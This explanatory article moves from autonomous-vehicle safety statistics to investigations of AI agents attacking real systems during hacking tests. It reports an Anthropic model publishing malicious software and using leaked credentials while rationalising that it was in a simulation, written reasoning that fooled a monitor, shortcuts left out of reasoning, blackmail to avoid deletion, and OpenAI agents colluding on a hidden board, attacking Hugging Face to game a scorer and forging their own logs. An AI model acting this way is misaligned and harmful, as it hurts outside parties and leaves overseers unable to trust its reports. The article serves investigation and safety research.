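*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the same figure from the study. Here, 95% confidence means that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 1 in 20 chance of driving that far without a death, so a fleet that manages it is probably safer. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover the distance.

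If the fleet causes one death, the distance rises to about 435 million miles. At the 2022 human rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet with no deaths would need only about 224 million miles, because a higher human rate is easier to beat.

Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. If every trip was a full 11.2-mile loop, they covered about 560,000 miles. Even a fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would have had a 94% chance of driving that far without killing anyone.

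Measuring a death rate to within 20% either way takes far longer. Researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive that far. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, objects to assuming such a small fleet. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would need only 14 years.

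### Waymo's 270 million miles

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The formula above doesn't apply directly to these figures, even though the distance is close to 275 million miles, because it covers only deaths.

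The comparison group is the average human driver on surface streets in the areas where Waymo operates, and the figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo says it had 841 fewer injury crashes, which implies about 185 where human drivers would have had about 1,026. Chance can't plausibly explain such a large gap.

The figure for serious crashes depends on far fewer events. Through March 2026, Waymo reported 47 fewer serious crashes, a 94% reduction, which implies about 3 instead of 50. Because chance can greatly affect such a small count, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%. Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco area accounted for 90% of the miles, so the averages are less informative about Austin and Atlanta.

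Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, reports that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. The size of the safety benefit also depends on which crashes are counted. An earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles found an 80% reduction in crashes with reported injuries but only a 55% reduction in crashes reported to the police. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, whereas a city might reasonably expect a robotaxi to match a sober professional.

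Another possible objection is that many people drive older cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims that addressed this by comparing Waymo with drivers of the newest cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) provides a partial check without mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars. If driverless cars are especially good at avoiding crashes at junctions, those crashes should make up a smaller share of their total. The results agree with Waymo's about which types have fallen most, but they can't show how much safer the cars are overall.

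These figures seem strong enough to show that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than average drivers do, but they leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash.

### From one school bus to a recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA learned of it from a news report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely occurred (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

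Waymo's engineers were already examining a rise in such events. They traced it to a software release that had reached most cars in mid-September, according to the company's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had long designed its cars to move out of the way of buses. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior, so it sometimes calculated that the car was blocking a school bus and should drive on.

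Waymo updated the cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 of them on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The faulty release had been in wide use for about two months, during which the cars drove perhaps 16 million miles. They had driven many more miles before September, but data from those miles could not have revealed the fault because it did not yet exist.

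A week before the recall, NHTSA asked for evidence about both single incidents and the fleet in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). For each incident, it wanted video from at least 30 seconds before to 30 seconds after, the paths the software had planned and predicted, and an explanation of the decision. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Tanya Topka, who runs the agency's defects office, had asked Waymo about 19 documented incidents in Austin, but calculating a rate from them requires the number of encounters.

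The problem continued after the update. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, according to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A simple count would group this incident with those from the autumn, but fixing how the software responds when the car blocks a bus would not have corrected the assistant's answer.

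On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*). The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

According to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026), Waymo replies that it has had no school bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a car gets a citation only if somebody catches the violation. The share of stopped school buses that the cars passed before and after the update would be more informative, as would the number of later incidents that began with a wrong answer from a remote assistant.

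## Why one Claude run attacked real systems

Uber's logs recorded what the car's software had calculated, so investigators could trace why it didn't brake in time. An AI agent's transcript often includes the model's written reasons for what it does, but the model can act on different reasons, so the transcript may be less helpful than it seems. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic explained three security incidents mainly by what its models had written at the time, but it withdrew that explanation six weeks later.

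### What the model did

The incident that came to worry Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic was testing the model's hacking skills with a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which a model has to break into a made-up company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt told the model that it had no internet access. It did have access, because Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercise, had misunderstood each other about how the test machines were set up.

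The run lasted 1,881 actions, and the model reached the internet at about the thirtieth. By about action 70 it had decided to publish malicious software in a public library that programmers install code from, to get the made-up company to install it. It spent most of the session trying to get an account there, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. It published the software at around action 1,400. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that install new software to check it. One of the systems leaked login details, which the model used to get into a real security company's database. The library removed the software within an hour.

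An investigator can establish all of this from the transcript and the records of the organisations involved, but doing so takes some care. Anthropic first wrote that the software had been available for about 90 minutes, then corrected the figure. Anthropic found the run only because it searched 141,006 test runs in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

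### The explanation Anthropic withdrew

Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the genuine organisations that vouched for the identity of the websites it visited. It also took the year shown on the computers, 2026, as proof that somebody had staged the environment.

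Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) largely accepted this account. It said the models held a false but arguably reasonable belief that Anthropic's prompt had encouraged. It therefore called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, meaning how reliably a model acts as its developers intend.

The distinction affects what Anthropic should do next. If a false prompt misled the model, Anthropic can correct the prompt and disconnect the test machines, but a better prompt may not be enough if the model attacks even when it has good reason to think the systems are real. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating such behaviour, calls a harmful action a mistake if the AI system didn't realise it was doing harm, and misalignment if it knew it was going against the user's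 intent.

Anthropic's first guess was reasonable. The essay lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour had a fairly innocent explanation. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. They stopped doing this once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems. But Anthropic's July report gave a reason to doubt that guess, observing that a human who had gone to such lengths would probably have realised this was no longer just a test.

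In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an interim account from 31 August, Anthropic had already blamed the models' reasoning and their willingness to do harm as well as the set-up, but it did not settle how much the models had known. On 9 September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. It attributed the mistake to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly. Its new explanation is that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue (*biased reasoning*) and kept trying to solve the task even when this could hurt someone (*recklessness*).

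### The same evidence without the story around it

To test the model's stated belief, researchers showed the evidence from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5. Each copy saw the result of one action, without anything that had come before, and judged whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly did so in only three cases, or about 1%. It described 72% of the results as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%. (Three cases are 1% of roughly 270 results, so the comparison apparently covers only part of the run.)

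So the model could recognise real systems, and a lack of skill can't explain the attack. The gap still exaggerates the bias somewhat, because the researchers asked the copies a direct question, whereas the original model volunteered an opinion on only some results. This makes little difference, because the original recognised real systems less than 2% of the time even if we count only the results it commented on.

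A better excuse is that the original had read a prompt saying there was no internet, and the copies had not. The original could therefore reasonably interpret what it saw differently, just as someone who knows she is on a film set would think differently about a passing police car than someone who sees it in the street.

That excuse should become weaker as evidence accumulates. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each independent piece of evidence is twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. After seven pieces, it should think it 56% likely that the internet is real. After 14, it should be over 99% sure. The model can avoid this conclusion by supposing that the simulation is elaborate enough to produce the same evidence, and Mythos 5 wrote things like that. But then its evidence could not distinguish a simulation from the real internet,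 which is a poor basis for attacking anyone. Mythos 5 also never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

### Written reasoning can hide things or persuade

Investigators still have to start with the chain of thought, because it suggests what to test. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that even a perfectly accurate way of answering yes-or-no questions about a model would not replace it, because someone would still have to think of the right questions. Anthropic says that, of its four main methods, it trusts the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Given what happened in July, Anthropic seems to rank these two methods a little too high.

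A model can leave its real reasons out of its written reasoning. Google reported an example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During a training run, Google had accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts based on what it wrote in its reasoning. The model then discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts the model admitted to would have thought the penalty had solved more than half of the problem. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

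Anthropic also tries to avoid training on the chain of thought, because doing so could teach a model to hide its reasoning. This spring it found that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its training runs. If Mythos 5 was affected, its written reasoning is less trustworthy evidence.

But in the incident, Mythos 5 argued at length that its surroundings were simulated, persuasively enough to mislead another AI model. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards and flags dangerous behaviour, and it flagged only about 1% of the run's actions. When the researchers removed the chain of thought and left the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

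An auditor could conclude from this that it is better to read the model's actions before its reasons. But ignoring the reasons altogether would be a mistake. The same monitor would have caught another of the incidents only because the model had written about the harm it was doing.

Even a reason that a model states plainly may have little effect on what it does. The essay cites a finding by Macar and colleagues about tests in which models blackmail people to avoid deletion. Sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had almost no effect on how often blackmail followed.

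### Asking the model what it thinks

Researchers can also question the model about a run after it has ended. They cut the transcript short, insert a question from a human, and have the model answer as if someone had paused the test. Anthropic did this at many points in the Mythos 5 run, asking whether the model's actions might affect real systems.

Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of answers. By action 250 it did so in about 15%, and by the time it published the software, it almost never did. This counts heavily against the July explanation. If the prompt had simply misled the model, it should have started out confident and become less so as evidence of the real internet accumulated. But it became more confident as it put more work into the plan.

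The answers also depended on how much of the run the model could see. Long runs exceed what a model can read at once, so the software occasionally replaces the earlier part with a summary. The rate at which the model acknowledged possible harm fell to nearly zero after the first summary, then rose to about 40% after the second. It is hard to say what the model "believed" if a summary could change its answers that much.

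When the model admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was carrying on. It took back the admission and insisted that everything was simulated in 56% of cases, and it stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it would go ahead at those odds, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1% and 2%.

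The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers, but in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. Anthropic sees this as a sign that the model plays down its concerns when it talks to people. That may be right, but Anthropic also found that other changes in wording affected the answers, so the increase may not have come from calling the note private.

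All of these answers come from conversations outside the test. They can show that the model's account of itself is inconsistent, but not which version, if any, was true of the original run.

### Looking inside the model

A language model computes its text from long lists of numbers called *activations*. Anthropic tried to work out what these represent using a tool that describes them in ordinary sentences. The model explicitly called its environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions. For 44 of them (19%), the tool's description indicated that the environment was real, even though the surrounding text expressed no doubt that it was simulated.

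A second tool measured how closely the activations resembled those that normally come before a particular word. In sentences calling the environment simulated, it found this resemblance for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar text, although the model had not written any such words.

If these readings are right, the model had doubts that it didn't write down. But the first tool sometimes produces made-up descriptions, and we can't interpret the 19% without knowing how often it reports a real environment when the model is in a genuine simulation. Some of its other descriptions also have an innocent explanation. For example, it described certain answers as "building a justification for continuing", but that would also fit a model that sincerely thought it was in a simulation and was explaining why. Anthropic calls these results inconclusive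 on their own, which seems fair.

### Changing the evidence and running the model again

Resampling doesn't rely on the model's explanation of its own behavior. The researchers went back to action 67, just before the model committed to publishing the software, and edited the result it had received. In some versions they added signs of a real system, such as genuine security certificates, and in others signs of a fake one. They let the model continue for five turns, with another Claude model simulating replies from the outside world.

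When the researchers added more signs that the system was real, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it took actions outside the test in about 45% of reruns with or without those signs. When the researchers started the reruns from action 58 instead, it did so in between 74% and 89% of them, and the added signs again made no clear difference. In one rerun, the model wrote that its target was either real or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

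If the belief in a simulation had allowed the attack, weakening that belief should have made attacks rarer. So this experiment seems to be the strongest evidence against the July explanation.

When the researchers added a line telling the model it was connected to a live machine on the public internet, it never published the software by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead. That is mildly reassuring, because a model that wanted to hurt real people would have had no reason to look for a simulated target, but the targets of attacks aren't usually labeled as real.

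Reminders of the rules quickly lost their effect. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the last thing it read was a message limiting it to the systems named in its task, but in only 40% when that message came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects the model kept going partly because of the momentum of its previous actions.

The same method gave a different answer for Claude Opus 4.7. In four runs of another exercise, the model attacked a real company with almost the same name as the made-up target. The model wrote that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. The researchers changed what the model saw and counted how often it still attacked the company.

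| Change to the transcript | Reruns acting against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system refusing access | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with 48 reruns per row, which would mean the first two differ by a single rerun. More evidence that the company was real made no difference, since the model already thought so. Evidence that the model had no permission made a large difference, and in nearly all of the remaining 23% of reruns it only read pages or data. Counting attacks on outside systems would have put Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 in the same category, but a clear notice refusing access would address one model's problem much better than the other's.

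### The model that stopped by itself

One of the three incidents had looked encouraging in July. An unreleased research model lost its target when the test machine shut down on schedule. It searched for the target on the internet, concluded after many tests that the internet was a replica, and broke into a real organisation's system. Then it recognised a company's name, wrote that the company was outside the exercise, and stopped. Anthropic noted that this was the newest of the three models and that newer models might be responding better, but warned against concluding much from three incidents.

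In September, the researchers reran the model from the moment of recognition, for up to ten further actions. The model backed off in 5.5% of reruns. When they replaced the company's name with an invented one, the model never backed off. So the real name probably mattered in the original run, but stopping at that point was unlikely even with it.

The model might still have stopped later. If every further ten actions had given it a new and independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If it had kept repeating the same reasoning, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

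Permission to quit made more difference to the model's behaviour than recognising a name. The researchers edited the instructions to let the model end a broken exercise without penalty, then reran it from the point where it discovered that its target was gone. It gave up within four turns every time.

A fourth incident, which Anthropic discovered in August, fits this well. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but the command didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and also broke into an outsider's system. An investigator who asked only what these models believed about the internet could easily have overlooked the broken command.

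### Does a rerun reveal the original cause?

A rerun from action 67 keeps the first 66 actions fixed, so it can test why the model took the next step but not why it had got that far. The fading reminders suggest that some of the misbehaviour may come from the model continuing what it had already begun.

Chance also played a part in the original act. If a model goes ahead in 45% of unchanged reruns, it may have done so the first time because the random choice of tokens happened to go that way.

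Even the finding that realistic evidence made no difference is only about the average effect. The evidence could have deterred the model in some reruns and encouraged it in others, so equal rates are consistent with a wide range of probabilities of causation in the original run. The effect of the plain statement about the public internet is easier to interpret, because the statement eliminated the original route in every rerun. If the reruns were realistic, it would very probably have done so in the original run too.

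That condition is hard to meet, because another model had to invent the internet's replies. Editing a transcript can also affect behavior in ways unrelated to the edit's meaning. In the research model's case, researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying either that the environment was real or that it was simulated. The model then backed off in 100% of reruns with the "real" sentence and 0% with the "simulated" one. But a neutral sentence also raised the rate, from 5.5% to 14%. Without that control, someone might have attributed a similarly small change to the evidence.

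The counts also depend on how the outcome is defined. In a separate test starting from action 67, Anthropic measured only whether Mythos 5 continued with its plan on the next turn, which it did about 77% of the time. In the other experiment, 45% of runs took actions outside the test. AI models did most of the grading, and Anthropic advises trusting differences between conditions more than any single rate.

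Reruns mainly measure how often a model behaves a certain way when restarted from a chosen point. Inferring the original cause from them is reasonable when one change moves that rate almost to zero or 100% and a neutral change does not. In the Mythos 5 case, reruns are more useful for ruling out an explanation than for providing a complete one.

They also don't show where the tendency came from. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included early exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It released the version without them, partly because employees found it more usable, and now thinks that leaving them out was a mistake. In a later experiment, it trained a half-finished copy of the model with more of these exercises. That copy's reasoning averaged 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, while Mythos 5's averaged 4.1.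 The difference suggests that leaving out the exercises contributed to the tendency, but Anthropic found no single root cause, and the comparison rests on 12 invented scenarios that another AI model scored.

### How often would it happen again?

One transcript can't show how common the behaviour is, so Anthropic built simulated exercises with no permitted solution and ran each model from the beginning, rather than partway through an attack it hadn't started. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model did something like plant malicious software, deceive a person or break into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs. Among newer models, the rate was 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

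With 150 runs, chance could move the first figure by about six percentage points either way, so the newer models are clearly better in this test. The figures are much weaker evidence about ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often real users create a task like this one. The models also did severe harm only when they wrote, correctly this time, that at least part of the situation was fake.

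The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the real internet for a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people or organisations. Allowing for chance, the true rate for that exercise could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. This range is far below 82%, even though "beyond the intended scope" is a looser standard than "severely harmful". The exercises were different, so the gap doesn't make either figure wrong, but it is a good reason not to treat 82% as a forecast.

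In the worst of those runs, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the code (AISI, 2026). No real harm resulted. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August the institute's researchers were not yet sure when the model had understood that its actions were real.

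The institute then did its own investigation, in which Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise as a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often argued, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. A second team studying a different incident thus found much the same mismatch between what the model said and what it did, and the mistaken internet connection in Anthropic's test can't explain it here.

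Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model writes that it knows it is in one. That seems sensible because Mythos 5 wrote the same thing during the incidents, when it was on the real internet.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

Replications estimate how often a model misbehaves under certain conditions, but they can't show whether it has already done so elsewhere. Anthropic's first search, in July, missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. It found this set, which included the Opus 4.6 incident, in August while collecting material for an outside investigator. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts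 for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

This is fairly good evidence that such incidents were rare in Anthropic's own testing and training. The search found the four known cases, but that is only a modest check on it, since a method that catches half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The people who designed the search also knew what those four looked like. The reviewer was an AI model, like the monitor that Mythos 5's reasoning had misled, though the reviewer did pick out the Mythos 5 run.

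As with Waymo's cars and school buses, a useful estimate of Claude's risk of attacking someone requires the number of times a model faced the situation, in this case an unsolvable hacking task with an open internet connection. Anthropic has not reported that number. Dividing the seven runs involved in the four incidents by all 481 million transcripts would give the wrong rate, because most of those transcripts probably didn't involve that situation.

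Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the models. It has published a lightly edited transcript of the Mythos 5 run so that others can check its analysis, and has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. METR gets wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and can interview employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially covered eight weeks, with an option to extend. No findings from the investigation seem to be public yet. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a METR review published in October, was based only on Anthropic's August risk report, without that access.

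## Investigating the Hugging Face attack from a huge and partly false record

Anthropic's researchers could study the Claude Mythos 5 attack by reading one transcript closely. But the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, involved about 700 agents, and most of the transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens. Nobody could have read them all in time, so the investigators had to sample transcripts from a single event, as a pollster samples voters.

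OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the *flag*. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but they found a way to leave each other messages on an internal server that supplied them with software. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

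The agents worked out how to calculate the flags within hours. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had not used the intended weakness. Many of the agents attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check for this, so they could have passed just by submitting the flags.

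### Six days at OpenAI

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how they reconstructed the attack during three two-day visits to OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

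They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed, a question OpenAI added.

At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. That search is a sensible way to find out how the agents got in, but a bad way to find out how many joined, because it tends to leave out agents that read the message board and did not take part.

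The set of 285 transcripts was also much too small. On their second visit, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and could find the transcripts of the agents that wrote them for only a minority. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and found that the set held about 30% of the activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. Not counting duplicates, the two sets together contained about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

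The extra transcripts changed the findings. Wijk and colleagues had thought that "PHASEONE", a word the agents kept using, was a project stage, but it was an agent's name. They also did not discover until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts.

### What 100 random messages could show

The investigators repeated the test on the larger set with another 100 random messages. They traced 93 messages to the exact actions that produced them, and about six more to an agent but not to a specific action. Allowing for chance, the transcripts probably held the actions behind 86% to 97% of the messages. Wijk and colleagues put the share at a bit over 90%. Most of the gaps seem to come from transcripts that broke off early, or from activity that was lost when an agent's virtual machine reset.

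This check takes little effort and makes statements about what "the agents" did much more credible. But it can't show that nothing important is missing. If the 50 most important of the board's roughly 63,000 messages had come from agents without transcripts, a random sample of 100 messages would have a 92% chance of including none of them. The check also covers only agents that used the board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without posting there would be missing from the messages as well as the transcripts.

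The investigators also had to reconstruct the times of the agents' actions, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. They found moments when an agent happened to see the correct time and used these to estimate the times in between. To test this method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, though one was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to come in clusters, so estimates for the stretches between clusters are probably less accurate.

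### How far one agent's orders spread

One coordinating agent had sent hundreds of assignments to others. Its own transcript could show that it sent them, but not how many agents they eventually reached. The investigators therefore picked 30 agents at random and traced where their assignments had come from. Nine had received at least one from the coordinator, directly or through other agents.

With only 30 agents sampled, the true share could be from about 15% to 49%, or roughly 180 to 590 of the 1,200 agents. Even the low end means that one agent's plans reached many others. The coordinator had sent only about 10% of all assignments while it was active, so counting its messages would have understated its reach.

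The sample doesn't show that this agent was responsible for the attack. To find out how the attack began, the investigators had to follow particular messages. On 9 July, the agent that had started the board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone had login details. On 10 July, another agent found login details that users had exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers return private data.

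About 20% of the agents already established on the board were taking part in the attack when another agent confirmed this discovery. That share then rose rapidly to over 90%. The timing suggests that the discovery led more of them to join, and some agents wrote that they were switching to the Hugging Face project because of it. The percentages and the messages are more convincing together than either would be alone.

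### When the agents can change the log

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries that the agents themselves had made. The entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, so this doesn't mean that 7% of the record is false. The true number of affected transcripts is probably higher, because the automated search missed several cases the investigators knew about, and careful forgeries would be the hardest to find.

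If an agent can change a log, an investigator should treat each entry as a claim to check against records the agent could not reach. People usually trust a log more than a witness because it records what the agent did, regardless of what anyone says later, but that reason no longer holds when the agent can change the log.

OpenAI had such a record when it connected its agents to the break-in. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to its own incident, and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. The agents might have falsified one company's records, but making two companies' records agree would have been much harder. Crash investigators used the same kind of check when they compared Uber's speed data with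 Volvo's.

The message board is a less independent check, because the agents wrote it. By the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July, agents had gained administrator control of the server. The investigators think it unlikely that the agents deleted or changed much, but they can't rule it out.

The agents' written reasoning helped to expose false records of actions. The agents said openly that they wanted to deceive the automated scorer, and apparently did not try to falsify the reasoning itself. In the Mythos 5 case, by contrast, a monitor caught more when researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions. It therefore seems best to compare the reasoning with the recorded actions and look for contradictions, rather than decide in advance which to believe.

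### AI analysts that made mistakes

The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One AI analyst left out a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One, for example, described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the agent had disguised it.

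GPT-5.6 Sol had also supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice it lying to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

The findings about motives depend on these analysts. They examined 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer and 89 as wanting solutions or other agents' transcripts (an agent could have several motives). The investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully. Checking a random sample by hand would have helped a lot, because finding no mistakes in 60 labels would have meant that the error rate was probably below 5%. Even accurate labels would describe only that hour, and agents that joined earlier or later may have had other motives.

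A finding that something never happened is even easier to overturn. The analysts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none that did. One overlooked message to a human would make "none" wrong, although it would still be true that agents hardly ever considered sending one.

### Questions the investigators could not answer

Nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had encrypted it and said that even its own researchers couldn't use it. This was a reasonable precaution after such an attack, but it ruled out the kind of resampling that had undermined Anthropic's first explanation. For example, the investigators couldn't restart an agent just before it joined and tell it that no scorer would read its transcript.

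OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It withheld some details of how the model was trained and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over 100. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report says so. This is useful because readers learn whether something important is missing, even if they can't learn what it is. Wijk and colleagues also admit that when they made judgements about editing, they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in.

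The agreed scope excluded three questions that METR had earlier proposed for investigations like this: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Even complete transcripts of one attack would not be enough to answer these questions, which would also take evidence from other incidents, reruns and training records.

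The investigation also covered a narrow range of dates. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The investigators say the period began on 26 June, but they saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the server and cleared an earlier message board.

### OpenAI's own report

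OpenAI published a technical report on the same day, 26 August, covering much of what the outsiders could not. In it, OpenAI traces the first message between agents to a training run on 12 May. In late May, an internal team noticed such messages and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. So there was a wider pattern, which the independent investigators had no mandate to look for.

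OpenAI also reviewed millions of runs to look for causes in training. During one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed systems they should not have touched, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply. Training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. In one case, an agent broke into the place where a reference program was stored, copied the program and got full credit for the copy.

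This is a plausible explanation, but a rising rate doesn't prove it. The model was also becoming more capable, and a more capable model may find more ways to break rules even if training rewards none of them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account, says only that this reinforcement "may have contributed".

The evidence that the test itself contributed is stronger. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. This fits the transcripts, in which agents often concluded that their task was impossible before looking for a way to cheat. Some of the effect may arise because an agent that can't finish its task has longer to find the board.

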